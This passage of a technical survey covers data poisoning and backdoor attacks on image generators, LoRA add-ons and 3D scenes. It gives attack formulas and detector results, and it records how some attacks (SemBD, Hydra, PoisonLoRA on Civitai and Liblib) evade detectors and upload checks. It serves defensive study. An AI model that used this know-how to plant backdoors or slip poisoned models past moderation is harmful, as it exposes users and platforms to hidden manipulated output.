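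FID differed significantly in three of the six comparisons. It was worse for both Diffusion StyleGAN attacks on faces and better for the vanilla and baking soda attack. The paper argues that the final scores were nearly identical and that a real victim would have no set of clean models to compare with. The second point is persuasive, because the victim would also compute FID against the poisoned training set, and a generator that reproduces a planted correlation matches that set well. The claim that people can't see the difference rests on sample images printed in the paper, not on a test with participants.

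Unpoisoned generators also shift feature frequencies, which makes checks on single features even less useful. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on CelebA and compared feature frequencies in the output with those in the data. The frequencies of clear-cut features differed by an average of 0.7 percentage points, and those of features that lie on a spectrum by more than 3. Better image-quality scores did not reliably come with smaller shifts.

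### Checking the right pair

A test on pairs of features easily detects this kind of change. Kim, Kwon and Uh (2023), in *Attribute Based Interpretable Evaluation Metrics for Generative Models*, drew three sets of 10,000 CelebA photographs with the same numbers of men, women and people in glasses. In sets A and B only men wore glasses, and in set C only women did. Their software scored how strongly each image showed each of 20 features, then measured how far the scores diverged between sets.

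| Divergence | A and B | A and C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single features, average | 1.52 | 1.51 |
| All pairs, average | 6.14 | 9.60 |
| The pair "men" and "eyeglasses" | 5.68 | 251.34 |

The single-feature score did not detect the reversal at all. The average over all pairs rose only modestly because just one of the 190 pairs had changed, so a defender has to check each pair separately.

In *RA-ClipScore*, Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with a newer scoring method, and the pair score rose from 2.8 to 79. Surprisingly, the single-feature score for eyeglasses also rose, from 4.5 to 694. Their sets may have contained different numbers of people in glasses, or the software may score glasses differently on women and men. If the second explanation is right, scores that measure how strongly a feature appears might reveal some associative attacks that counting would miss.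 Neither group tested a poisoned model, and a complete reversal is an easy case to detect.

CelebA's 40 labelled features form 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs, and a computer can easily count them all across 200,000 images. Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, calculated the correlations between 39 of the features over the full dataset as the first step of an audit unrelated to poisoning. Mohus and colleagues argue that checking pairs is infeasible in practice because the computation required grows "exponentially" with the number of features, but by their own formula it grows with the square of that number.

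### Knowing what the correlation should be

Deciding which of the 780 correlations are wrong is harder. Mohus and colleagues propose a defence in which the trainer measures the association between every pair of labelled features and flags the pairs with the most extreme associations. The trainer then makes each flagged pair independent by resampling the data, relabelling it, or running the attack in reverse. The researchers tested neither this defence nor their argument that existing detectors for outliers and backdoors would fail because each poisoned image looks normal on its own.

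They acknowledge that the plan needs labels, may discard a lot of data, and can't easily separate planted associations from genuine ones. The last problem is serious in CelebA, where Park and He found a correlation of 0.80 between heavy makeup and lipstick, and of −0.79 between being labelled male and wearing lipstick. A filter for extreme values would flag both before it reached a planted correlation of 0.6. Making lipstick independent of sex would then require discarding much of the dataset or adding many images of men wearing lipstick.

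The filter also cannot detect an attack that erases a correlation. By the formula above, replacing about 12% of the CelebA training images would reduce the natural correlation between cheekbones and sex to zero, making that pair look the least suspicious in the table.

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argued that, without assumptions about what clean data look like, nobody can distinguish a planted feature from a natural one in an image classifier's training data. When they pasted hats onto pictures of cats, the classifier learned to treat a hat as a sign of a cat, much as it might have from an ordinary dataset with many cats in hats. They therefore assume that the planted feature is the strongest in the data, but an attacker who settles for a moderate correlation would violate that assumption.

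The defender therefore needs a trusted reference. Comparing a generator's output with its own training set wouldn't reveal the planted correlation, because it is in both. Mohus and colleagues mention a small trusted dataset as a way to strengthen their defence, although elsewhere they call guaranteed clean datasets unrealistic. If the attacker altered a published dataset after its release, checking the files against the original hashes would be enough. If the attacker assembled the dataset, the reference must come from another source and show the same kind of people or scenes. For example, comparing CelebA with passport photographs would make its lipstick correlations look suspicious.

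The reference set does not need to be large if the features are common. With 1,000 trusted images, chance alone moves a correlation near zero by about 0.03. Testing 780 pairs at the usual 5% threshold would produce about 39 false alarms. Flagging only shifts larger than about 0.13 would make even one false alarm unlikely, and this threshold is still well below the 0.6 in the example. Checking 1,000 features, or half a million pairs, would raise it only to about 0.17.

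Rare features are harder to protect. Among 1,000 trusted images, a feature that occurs in 1% of pictures appears about ten times, too few to measure its correlation with other features. An attacker also needs the least poison to change the correlations of rare features, and can target a feature that nobody has labelled. Kim and colleagues extract their list of features automatically from machine-written captions. This approach would widen a defender's search, but only to features that appear in the captions.

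## Triggered backdoors in diffusion models and the detectors built against them

Anyone who generates enough ordinary images from a model can measure a planted correlation or an unprompted logo, but a triggered backdoor does nothing until someone supplies the trigger. Most defences therefore look for traces that the trigger leaves inside the model while it generates an image. Attackers have moved from using fixed pixel patterns as triggers to using fixed words and, in 2026, meanings that a user can phrase in many ways.

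### A pattern hidden in the starting noise

*How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) described the first such attack, BadDiffusion. It targets generators that take no written prompt and start from pure noise, so the attacker has to put the trigger in the noise. If the starting noise contains a chosen pattern, such as a pair of glasses, the model produces the attacker's target image. Otherwise it works normally.

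For the poisoned examples, BadDiffusion replaces the usual noisy image, a·x + b·ε, with

noisy image = a·y + (1 − a)·r + b·ε

where r is a picture with the trigger pasted on. At low steps, a is close to 1 and the mixture looks like the target. At the last step, a is close to 0, which leaves r plus noise. Subtracting r from both sides shows why the network can learn this:

noisy image − r = a·(y − r) + b·ε

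This is the usual training procedure with the noise centred on r instead of zero. The network has to predict ε plus a fraction of r, about half of r at the noisiest step. Each step of generation therefore removes some of the trigger along with the noise, until only the target is left.

*How to Backdoor Diffusion Models* (2023) describes BadDiffusion, an attack that alters both the training data and the diffusion steps. The attacker therefore has to control the training, and supplying pictures is not enough. Fine-tuning a clean model is sufficient, which takes less computation than training one from scratch. *TrojDiff* (2023), a concurrent attack, also shifts the noise, but it can use a whole picture as the trigger and mixes it in on a separate schedule, according to the survey *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024). *VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023), by the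 team behind BadDiffusion, later extended the method to models that take written prompts.

The shifted noise also gives the backdoor away. A clean network treats a pattern added to the starting noise as more noise and returns roughly all of it, whereas a BadDiffusion network returns only about half of its own trigger. Elijah, a defence whose authors include all three creators of BadDiffusion, uses this difference to recover an unknown trigger by optimisation. It searches for a pattern τ that minimises

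‖ average of ε̂(ε + τ) − λ·τ ‖

where the average covers many draws of noise and λ is a fixed fraction. It then generates images from noise containing the recovered pattern and checks whether they are nearly identical. Its authors reported close to 100% accuracy across hundreds of clean and backdoored models, which leaves little room for false alarms. The search only works if the trigger shifts the noise, however, so it doesn't help against triggers in the text.

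### Words as triggers

BadT2I, from 2023, plants a text trigger through poisoned pairs of images and captions. The trigger can be an invisible character or a harmless-looking sentence. The attacker might add it to some captions about dogs and pair them with pictures of cats. The network reduces its error by using the trigger to tell these pairs from the rest. The attack also adds a term to the training loss that helps preserve normal behaviour, so the full attack requires control of training as well as the data.

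Other attacks produce the same behaviour without any poisoned pictures. Rickrolling retrains only the text encoder, the network that turns a prompt into numbers, so that a prompt containing the trigger gets the same numbers as the attacker's target prompt. EvilEdit directly calculates new values for a few of the model's matrices, without data or training, in about a second according to its title.

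A defender who has the training data might find BadT2I's mismatched pairs by checking captions against pictures, but nothing in any dataset would reveal EvilEdit, which edits the model directly. Direct edits also appear more reliable. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared earlier attacks in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* and found that BadT2I succeeded 54% of the time, Rickrolling 98% and EvilEdit 100%.

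### Traces in attention and activations

Most detectors for text triggers examine cross-attention, the part of the generator where words influence the picture. Each position in the image produces a query, Q, and each word produces a key, K, and a value, V. The layer computes

response = softmax(Q·Kᵀ/√d)·V

where d is the length of the keys. The softmax turns the match between a position and each word into weights that add up to 1, and the position receives the weighted average of the values. Plotting one word's weights over the whole image gives an attention map, which shows where that word has influence. In a normal prompt about a cat and a butterfly, the two words have different maps.

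When a prompt contains a trigger, the cross-attention maps of the other words tend to resemble the trigger's map, because the whole image depends on the trigger. T2IShield detects this with two tests. The simpler one, FTT, measures how much the maps differ from one another and flags prompts whose maps differ too little. The other, CDA, compares the finer pattern of correlations among the maps with known examples.

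NaviT2I uses neuron activations instead. As Li, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, it masks one word at a time and measures how much the network's early activations change, allowing for how much the word contributes to the prompt's meaning. A word with a disproportionately large effect is a likely trigger. UFID varies the prompt slightly, generates several images and flags the prompt if the images stay suspiciously alike, so it doesn't need access to the model's internals.

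Chen and colleagues tested all these detectors on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Each detector's column in the table gives the percentage of triggered prompts it caught and, in brackets, its accuracy on a test set in which half the prompts were clean. The first row instead gives the percentage of prompts it wrongly flagged on a model with no backdoor.

| Attack | Part altered | Success | NaviT2I | UFID | T2IShield FTT | T2IShield CDA |
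| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (false alarms) | none | – | 10 | 19 | 11 | 5 |
| VillanDiffusion | image network | 91 | 99 (98) | 86 (87) | 97 (75) | 69 (79) |
| BadT2I | image network | 54 | 96 (91) | 47 (55) | 14 (52) | 7 (51) |
| Rickrolling | text encoder | 98 | 69 (88) | 68 (55) | 84 (47) | 70 (65) |
| EvilEdit | attention weights | 100 | 22 (54) | 37 (46) | 35 (56) | 11 (54) |
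| IBA | text encoder | 66 | 83 (50) | 26 (43) | 4 (41) | 0 (50) |
| SemBD | attention weights | 100 | 12 (53) | 20 (40) | 26 (57) | 2 (49) |

IBA uses a sentence structure as its trigger instead of a particular word, and SemBD is the group's own attack.

Detection rates alone can mislead. NaviT2I caught 83% of IBA's triggered prompts but scored 50% overall, which implies that it also flagged about 84% of the clean ones. By the same calculation, FTT flagged roughly 90% of clean prompts on the Rickrolling model. These estimates are rough because the paper's two sets of figures are slightly inconsistent, and for NaviT2I on Rickrolling they would imply a false-alarm rate below zero. Still, a false-alarm rate measured on a clean model seems to be a poor guide to the rate on a backdoored one. In IBA's case, this is probably because the attack damages the text encoder so badly that images from clean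 prompts no longer match their prompts well.

*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results for the same detectors. Across five attacks, accuracy was 73% to 86% for T2IShield and 80% to 96% for NaviT2I. On EvilEdit, NaviT2I reached 95%, compared with 54% in Chen and colleagues' test. Both groups used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, so the gap presumably comes from the choice of triggers, prompts and thresholds. Each group also had a reason to prefer its own result, since Chen and colleagues were presenting an attack, while Li, Liu and colleagues were presenting a new detector and using these methods as baselines. Anyone who relies on one of these detectors should test it on their own prompts.

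### A trigger defined by meaning

The SemBD backdoor is triggered by a scene, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard, however the user words it. Both "Outside in the yard, a cat pursued a butterfly" and the same sentence in the passive activate it. The model might then generate an image of an astronaut riding a horse on Mars.

This works because the text encoder gives similar numbers to sentences with similar meanings. The attacker writes 11 versions of the trigger sentence and adjusts the matrices W that turn the encoder's numbers, c, into keys and values. The adjustment minimises

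‖W·c(trigger) − W₀·c(target)‖² + 0.5·‖W·c(part) − W₀·c(part)‖²

where W₀ is the original matrix. The first term makes the trigger sentence produce the keys and values that a clean model would compute for the target prompt. The second term keeps fragments of the sentence working normally, so that "a cat in the yard" still produces a cat. The attacker needs the model's weights but no pictures.

The attack succeeded on all 100 test prompts, which GPT-5 had written and which were not used to plant the backdoor. Across five pairs of triggers and targets, success averaged 99.9% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6% on SDXL. Defining the trigger by meaning therefore did not reduce the success rate, but it did lead to false triggers. Prompts that omitted the setting activated the backdoor 18% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 30% on SDXL. On SDXL, prompts that omitted the cat did so 38% of the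 time. Similar scenes, such as a dog chasing a butterfly, had rates of 6% and 8%, and unrelated prompts never activated it.

Without the second term, fragments set off the backdoor about 80% of the time on both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. Giving the term more weight reduces false triggers but eventually weakens the attack. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, raising the weight from 0.5 to 1 cut the false-trigger rate from 3% to 0.3% in a broader test, while the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 96%. On SDXL, however, false triggers rose from 6% to 10%, and success dropped to 85%.

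Users could also enter the full trigger by chance. This is more likely with a scene such as a cat chasing butterflies, which people do ask for, than with an invisible character, which nobody types by accident. Accidental triggering would help an attacker who wants ordinary users to see the target image, but one who wants to keep the backdoor secret would have to choose a very unusual scene.

Three of the four detectors can barely detect SemBD. NaviT2I flagged 12% of SemBD's triggered prompts and 10% of prompts on a clean model. UFID flagged 20% and 19%, and CDA flagged triggered prompts less often than clean ones. Only FTT flagged triggered prompts somewhat more often, at 26% against 11%, and its result ranged from 12% to 36% when the researchers repeated the attack with different random seeds.

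T2IShield fails mainly because of the target, not the trigger. The astronaut scene contains several objects, which spread the attention across the image. When Chen and colleagues used a target with a single object, FTT caught 100% of the triggered prompts and CDA 98%, with overall accuracies of 80% and 88%. NaviT2I still caught only 34%. Its failure is easier to attribute to the trigger, since no single word has much more influence than its meaning warrants. EvilEdit, which uses fixed words, was already hard to detect in these tests, so using a meaning as the trigger may contribute less to SemBD's stealth than the table suggests.

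Repairing the model didn't work well either. The backdoor still succeeded more than 90% of the time after further training on clean pictures. Pruning, which removes part of the network, eliminated the backdoor once the researchers had removed half of the weights they targeted, but by then FID, the measure of distance from real images, had doubled from 24 to 48.

### Learning what normal generation looks like

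Newer detectors don't assume that a backdoor leaves a particular trace. The one in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* multiplies the attention scores by a constant before the softmax and measures how the response changes. Triggered prompts tend to produce larger and less regular changes than clean ones. The detector learns the normal range from a small set of clean prompts. Its developers report that it was on average 6.5 percentage points more accurate than the best earlier method, with larger gains against IBA.

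Li, Liu and colleagues train a small network, using only clean prompts, to predict how generation will develop from step to step. They summarise the attention, the partly finished image and the predicted noise at each step as a short list of numbers. The method flags a prompt as suspicious if the actual generation departs too far from the prediction over any short run of steps. It reached 97% to 99% accuracy on the five attacks. On BadT2I, accuracy was about 60% with only one of the three sources of information and 99% with all three.

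The paper includes a simple bound that shows which backdoors such a detector can miss. If the detector's prediction error on normal generation is at most η, and the backdoor pushes a step off course by δ, then the error on a triggered prompt is at least δ − η. The two cases are certain to be distinguishable only if δ is more than twice η, though a backdoor with a smaller δ might still be caught.

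The tests did not include SemBD. It might be hard to detect this way, because it makes the model behave much as a clean one would if given the target prompt. But the detector was 98.5% accurate against EvilEdit, which also imitates the target's keys and values, so the detector could work on SemBD too. Accuracy was lower on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has a newer architecture. The detector scored 91% against Rickrolling there, compared with 84% for NaviT2I and 42% for UFID, which is worse than guessing.

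### Damage to prompts without the trigger

All of these detectors need someone to enter a triggered prompt. In *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu (2026) found evidence of a backdoor without using the trigger. They used the Rickrolling attack to plant a backdoor in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 so that a trigger would produce black-and-white pictures. Afterwards, the ordinary prompt "a black and white photo of a cat" could produce a colour picture.

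Their measure, the semantic drift score, compares the numbers that the clean and backdoored encoders give to the same prompt:

drift = 1 − cos( f_clean(prompt), f_backdoored(prompt) )

The cosine is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so a drift score of 0 means no change by this measure. Chen and Zhu scored 120 prompts related to the attacker's target and 120 neutral ones. A related prompt might ask for a greyscale photo of a house, and a neutral one for an ordinary photo of it. Average drift for the related prompts was 9.43 times that for the neutral ones when the target was black-and-white style, 3.17 times when it was blur, and 1.50 times when it was a dog.

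They attribute this to the attack's two training goals, which are to pull every triggered prompt towards the target and to keep ordinary prompts where they were. The target hardly moves, but the encoder becomes more sensitive around it, so small differences in wording produce large shifts in its output. These shifts mostly follow a few directions, which makes them easier to distinguish from random change. The researchers also found that images matched their prompts less closely near the target of a Nightshade-style attack, which is consistent with Nightshade's known effect on related words.

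Earlier tests missed the damage because they averaged over general captions, few of which mention the target. The original work on Rickrolling reported only a small drop in how well images matched prompts, from about 0.30 to 0.28. Chen and Zhu found drops of up to 0.10, about a third of the score, for prompts related to black-and-white photography, and almost no drop for neutral prompts. The difference between the groups was statistically significant. When the target was the dog, the difference was not significant, although the worst-affected prompts still lost some accuracy.

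Removing the trigger is unlikely to repair this damage. T2IShield's repair method makes the trigger behave like an empty prompt, but Chen and Zhu point out that a prompt without the trigger still goes through the altered encoder and comes out just as distorted. They suggest retraining the encoder to match a clean one on a wide range of prompts.

A defender needs a clean copy of the encoder to use the drift score. The original encoders for models in the Stable Diffusion family are public. Comparing files would show that an encoder had changed, but legitimate fine-tuning changes the files too. The drift score could help distinguish a backdoor from legitimate fine-tuning, since a backdoor concentrates the change around one concept. The defender wouldn't know which concept, so they would have to scan many groups of related prompts for one that had moved much more than the others. Chen and Zhu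 did not test such a search.

Many backdoors would also pass this check. SemBD and EvilEdit leave the text encoder untouched, so their drift scores are zero for every prompt. A backdoor that added only one new word to the encoder's vocabulary, without retraining the rest, caused little change in images from ordinary prompts.

### Many backdoors in one model

People often fine-tune a shared model and upload the result for others to fine-tune again, so one model could pick up backdoors from several attackers. In *Awakening the Hydra*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated eight attackers modifying Stable Diffusion 1.5 in turn. Each backdoor used a trigger to replace one concept with another, such as sunglasses with a sandwich. The table shows the percentages of attacks that succeeded and of clean prompts drawn correctly, as judged by people.

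| Method | Success, 50 backdoors | Success, 500 backdoors | Clean prompts, 50 backdoors | Clean prompts, 500 backdoors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EvilEdit | 78 | 26 | 60 | 22 |
| Rickrolling | 74 | 63 | 91 | 81 |
| Nightshade | 82 | 87 | 83 | 59 |
| VillanDiffusion | 0 | 0 | 36 | 30 |
| Hydra | 99 | 98 | 98 | 97 |

EvilEdit worked every time with a single backdoor in Chen and colleagues' tests, but it ruins the model when attackers use it hundreds of times. Each edit changes the same few matrices, so later edits disturb earlier ones. The decline resembles the implosion that Ding and colleagues studied, in which a model can no longer fit all the contradictory pairings. VillanDiffusion's result is harder to explain, because it succeeded 91% of the time in the other study. The researchers may have adapted it poorly to this task.

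Hydra, the group's own method, avoids most of the interference. It searches a list of rare words for triggers that shift the chosen concept towards its target with little effect on other prompts. It then trains the text encoder to keep the injected concepts distinct. Finally, it trains the whole generator on clean pairs, poisoned pairs, and clean pairs with a trigger added to the caption. This last kind trains the model to ignore the trigger in other contexts. With random triggers instead of selected ones, 93% of the attacks still succeeded, but the model drew only 45% of clean prompts correctly. When five other kinds of attack followed Hydra, its success rate fell from 99% to 89%.

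Interference therefore limits careless attackers more than careful ones. It also gives users some protection, because a model with many crude backdoors would perform so badly that few people would want it.

The group reports that existing detectors do badly against Hydra. They measured detection with F1, which combines the share of triggered prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that are actually triggered. T2IShield scored between 8% and 32%, and DAA, which tracks changes in attention over time, scored between 20% and 66%. On a test set with equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, flagging everything would score 67%. But the group did not test NaviT2I, which is designed to find single words with an outsized effect and may be better suited to Hydra's triggers.

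### Backdoors in shared add-on files

Backdoors can also spread through LoRA add-on files. *Customization under Fire* tested two kinds of malicious LoRA. One adds a brand logo or a phishing web address to the picture in response to ordinary words, and the other produces violent or sexual images in response to a password known only to the attacker. GhostSplat, covered later, plants a backdoor in a reusable 3D model, which could spread the same way.

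Poisoning the training pictures was not enough for a reliable attack. With 10 of 50 pictures poisoned, five existing methods succeeded at most 7% of the time. The paper's own method, PoisonLoRA, succeeded 87% to 97% of the time in the same comparison. With PoisonLoRA, the attacker controls the training directly and prepares the malicious behaviour to withstand later changes to the weights.

This preparation matters because users mix LoRAs. When the researchers merged a LoRA carrying the phishing attack with a harmless one in equal parts, the attack still worked 97% of the time in prompts that also used both files' normal keywords. Giving the harmless file 1.5 times the weight reduced this to 73%. In tests on Civitai, the phishing and logo attacks succeeded every time, even after five successive merges. Someone who shares a merged file could pass on the backdoor without knowing it.

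The malicious files passed the upload checks on both Civitai and Liblib, a Chinese sharing site. According to the researchers, the sites moderate the sample images and match file hashes to stop people from reposting other users' work, but do not inspect the weights. A malicious LoRA can come with harmless sample images. The researchers deleted their private uploads soon afterwards, so the test doesn't show whether later scans or user complaints would have exposed them. Both sites acknowledged the researchers' reports but announced no specific changes.

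A site could inspect the weights with PEFTGuard, a detector that learns to separate clean add-on files from poisoned ones. After training on 200 of each, its best versions were 84% accurate on attacks with a familiar target and 78% on attacks with a new one. They caught all 50 poisoned files in each test, but also flagged 16 of 50 harmless files in the first and 22 of 50 in the second. The researchers conclude that an attacker could probably evade the detector by choosing a new target, but in these tests the new target led to more false alarms and no missed attacks.

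According to a case study the researchers cite, about 868,000 LoRAs are trained on Civitai each month. At those error rates, PEFTGuard would wrongly flag roughly 280,000 to 380,000 of them if nearly all were harmless. The site would need a second, more precise test before it could block anything.

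## StealthAttack: an object that appears from only one viewpoint of a 3D scene

In a 3D scene, the trigger can be the viewpoint, whereas in the image generators covered so far it is part of the input, such as a word or a pattern in the noise. StealthAttack, a method for 3DGS, makes a false object such as a dog or a car appear from one chosen camera position while most other views stay close to normal. It follows two attacks on NeRF, one that ruins the whole scene and another that changes a single view.

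### Spoiling a reconstruction to protect privacy

People who post photographs of their home may not want a stranger to build a 3D model of it. In *Shielding the Unseen*, Wu, Feng and Huang (2023) proposed altering the photographs before posting them, so that they look normal but ruin any NeRF fitted to them.

The alteration moves pixels instead of recolouring them. Each pixel takes its colour from a nearby point in the original photograph, and a limit, ρ, caps the distance. NeRF works out shape from where the same detail appears in different photographs, so the researchers expected small shifts to do more damage than changes of colour. The shifts, δ, solve a problem with two levels:

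choose δ to maximise the error of F* on the original photographs,
where F* is the NeRF that best fits the photographs shifted by δ

Evaluating a set of shifts properly would require fitting a whole NeRF to it, which would take far too long. The program instead alternates between ten steps of fitting the network to the current photographs and one adjustment of the shifts. Even so, a scene takes about six hours on one graphics card.

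On eight real scenes, the attack cut average PSNR from 26.73 to 19.99 decibels. PSNR may exaggerate the damage, because a sharp picture shifted by a few pixels also scores badly. But LPIPS, which is less sensitive to small shifts, also worsened, from 0.20 to 0.53, and the researchers describe visible blurring, especially near the edges of the picture.

Small shifts cause much of the damage. On a flower scene, PSNR fell from 28.60 to 24.54 at ρ = 1 and to 18.95 at ρ = 20. The researchers call the changes imperceptible but report no test with viewers.

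The poisoned photographs also work on software they were not made for. The researchers made them with TensoRF, a fast variant of NeRF, then trained the original NeRF on them. Its PSNR fell from 26.50 to 16.39, an even larger drop. The researchers did not test 3DGS.

This attack requires control of only the photographs. In the tests, standard software computed the camera positions from the altered photographs, as a stranger's software would. However, the owner has to alter every photograph. This is feasible for someone posting their own photographs, but it doesn't protect against a visitor who takes new ones.

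### A chosen image at one camera position

Jiang and colleagues also used two levels, but to plant a particular image in one view. Their method, IPA-NeRF, trains the real network on pictures from a copy that it pushes towards the false image. The copy minimises

‖copy's target view − false image‖² + η·Σ‖copy's neighbouring view − true neighbouring view‖²

Every pixel of the copy's pictures stays within ε brightness levels of the original photograph, and the real network minimises

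Σ‖network's view − altered picture‖²

over all the views except the target. The network therefore never trains on the false image directly. It has to pick the image up from faint changes in the other pictures. This probably works because a NeRF holds the whole scene in one set of weights, so training on some views also changes the rest.

The term with η reduces the damage to views from neighbouring angles. It is on when η is 1 and off when η is 0. By default, it covers eight camera positions at 13 degrees from the target and eight at 15 degrees. No photographs exist for these positions, so a NeRF trained on clean data renders the images. In a test that planted an image of the Earth in a Lego scene, the term raised PSNR on unseen innocent views from 26.29 to 28.08 decibels and lowered the false image's PSNR by only 0.6 decibels. The protection is strongest at the angles the term covers, and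 quality drops steeply closer to the target.

The next table gives PSNR in the same scene for three perturbation budgets.

| ε | Target view | Innocent views used in training | Unseen innocent views | Neighbouring views |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 23.95 | 28.89 | 26.56 | 22.54 |
| 16 | 25.31 | 31.07 | 29.65 | 24.63 |
| 32 | 25.24 | 33.32 | 28.08 | 22.79 |

The smallest budget gives the worst result in every column, which is odd for the innocent views because smaller changes should harm them less. Chance may explain part of this, since the table covers only one scene and other small changes in settings had effects of similar size. For example, when Jiang and colleagues penalised a single angle, changing it from 11 to 13 degrees lowered the training-view score by 2.8 decibels. The table still suggests that raising the budget above 16 does not improve the attack at the target view.

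Results also depend on the false image. Across eight synthetic objects, the picture of the Earth averaged 25.08 decibels at the target viewpoint, but a busier picture called "Starry" averaged only 19.27. Other unseen views averaged 26 to 27 decibels, compared with 29.79 for an unpoisoned NeRF, so concealment was far from perfect.

The false objects can look partly transparent, and object detectors do not always recognise them. When Jiang and colleagues planted a hot dog on a kitchen table, three of five detectors recognised it and the other two labelled it a cake. Only one of the five recognised a car planted in a garden.

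### Why this fails on Gaussian splatting

*StealthAttack* adapted IPA-NeRF to 3DGS and tested it on seven real scenes. The false object scored 13.23 decibels at the target view, compared with 13.21 for an ordinary 3DGS model with no attack.

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *GaussTrap*, made their own adaptation and had similar trouble. The picture of the Earth reached 14.08 decibels on the synthetic objects, compared with the 25.08 that Jiang and colleagues had reached with a NeRF. Both groups that made adaptations were presenting a rival method, so neither had much reason to make the adaptation work well, but their agreement is reassuring.

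The false object fails, like the chair pasted into one photograph of a room, because it is missing from the other views. During fitting, 3DGS makes the object's Gaussians more and more transparent, then deletes them.

*PDF-GS* (2026) shows that ordinary 3DGS also removes or blurs people and objects that move while a scene is being photographed, even without being set up to do so. Feed-forward models behaved similarly in at least one test, in *GhostSplat* (2026), where an object present in only one of two views was not successfully embedded in the scene.

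### Points where other photographs provide little evidence

StealthAttack looks for places to put the false object that only the target camera can see, so that the other photographs don't conflict with it. A place may be outside the other cameras' view, or something in the scene may hide it from them.

The software first builds a clean reconstruction and divides the space into small cells. It adds up the opacity of the Gaussians in each cell s to get a density ρ(s), then smooths the result to estimate the density at any point x:

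f(x) = (1/number of cells) × Σ K(x − centre of s)·ρ(s)

K is a bell-shaped weight that shrinks with distance. For each pixel of the false object, the software follows a ray from the target camera and finds the point of lowest density in front of the real surface. It places a point of the pixel's colour there, in the point cloud that 3DGS starts fitting from. It also pastes the object into the target photograph so that the fitting keeps the new points.

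Each pixel gets its own depth, so the points need not form a solid object. They line up into a dog when seen from the target camera, but from the side they may be scattered specks.

Density is only a rough guide to which places are hidden, because it measures how much matter is nearby rather than how many cameras can see the spot. The air in the middle of a room has almost no density, but nearly every camera looks through it. The exact density estimate doesn't seem to matter much, since varying the width of the smoothing a hundredfold changed PSNR at the target by at most 0.15 decibels.

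### Noise that fades during training

In scenes where the photographs overlap heavily, few hidden places exist. StealthAttack therefore also adds random noise to every photograph except the target. The noise differs from one photograph to the next, so they agree less and provide weaker evidence against the false object. It fades as training proceeds:

noise at step t = starting noise × (1 − t/T)

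where T is the total number of steps. By the end, the photographs are clean again and the fitting can recover detail in the innocent views. The timing probably helps the attacker. Since 3DGS normally stops adding and removing Gaussians halfway through training, the noise is at half strength or more for the whole period in which the program could delete the false ones.

The team tested the parts of the attack separately on seven real scenes from Mip-NeRF 360, a standard dataset. They counted an attack as successful if the false object scored above 25 decibels and the innocent views lost no more than 3 decibels.

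| What the attacker changes | Target PSNR | Innocent PSNR | Innocent LPIPS | Successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target photograph only | 13.22 | 29.46 | 0.164 | 0 of 7 |
| Photograph and noise | 13.31 | 27.79 | 0.286 | 0 of 7 |
| Photograph and placed points | 26.01 | 29.40 | 0.164 | 6 of 7 |
| All three | 27.04 | 27.76 | 0.286 | 7 of 7 |

The placed points account for almost all of the attack's effect. They raise the target score by nearly 13 decibels and leave the innocent views practically unchanged. Adding noise raises the target score by one more decibel and makes the attack succeed in one more scene, but the innocent views lose 1.6 decibels and their LPIPS worsens by about three quarters, which suggests a loss of fine detail. An attacker who cares about concealment would do better to leave the noise out unless the scene requires it.

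Weaker noise offers a compromise. With the starting noise cut by 70%, the target scored 26.47 and the innocent views 28.43.

The full attack also leaves an obvious trace in the finished model, which is much smaller. According to the supplement to *StealthAttack*, the average number of Gaussians fell from 2.6 million to 310,000, while training time rose from 15 minutes to 22. *StealthAttack* presents the smaller model as a way to save memory, but it is also a warning sign for a defender, because an ordinary fit to the same photographs would produce about eight times as many Gaussians.

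Results on other scenes were more mixed. On Tanks & Temples, another set of real captures, the false objects averaged 21.33 decibels, below the team's own threshold. In a wider test, 23 of 36 attacks put the target above 25 decibels, but the test let innocent views lose up to 8 decibels instead of 3. An 8-decibel loss means the mean squared error is about six times as large, which is hard to call stealthy.

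The attack works well with several targets. With false objects at four camera positions, the targets averaged 26.95 decibels and the innocent views 27.59, almost the same as with one false object.

### Camera coverage and neighbouring views

If the attack depends on places that other photographs don't constrain, it should fail where coverage is good. StealthAttack tests this on the Free dataset, whose cameras follow irregular paths. It ranks the camera positions in each scene by the density of what each one sees, as a proxy for how well other photographs cover that view. It then attacks the positions with the lowest, median and highest density.

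| Method | Easy (low coverage) | Median | Hard (high coverage) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StealthAttack | 29.94 | 26.66 | 17.53 |
| IPA-NeRF on Instant-NGP | 18.17 | 18.94 | 17.95 |
| IPA-NeRF adapted to 3DGS | 13.94 | 12.60 | 13.06 |

StealthAttack's PSNR at the target view falls by more than 12 decibels between the easy and hard positions. At the hard positions, its PSNR is no higher than that of IPA-NeRF applied to Instant-NGP, a fast NeRF variant, even though the team gave the NeRF versions only half their original amount of training. The team acknowledges that heavily overlapping views and complicated camera paths are the method's main limitation.

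The false object is also visible from positions close to the target viewpoint. In one scene, the team compared poisoned renders with clean ones as the camera moved up to 20 degrees to either side. StealthAttack mainly affected views within about five degrees, whereas IPA-NeRF affected most of the range. For someone circling an object three metres away, five degrees is about 26 centimetres. A visitor in virtual reality could therefore see the false object appear and vanish with a small step. A robot on a fixed route might pass through the affected zone without anyone comparing its views.

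### What the attacker has to control

StealthAttack describes the placed points as classical data poisoning and the noise as a backdoor attack with a small change to training. For either one, an attacker needs more access than for poisoning photographs alone.

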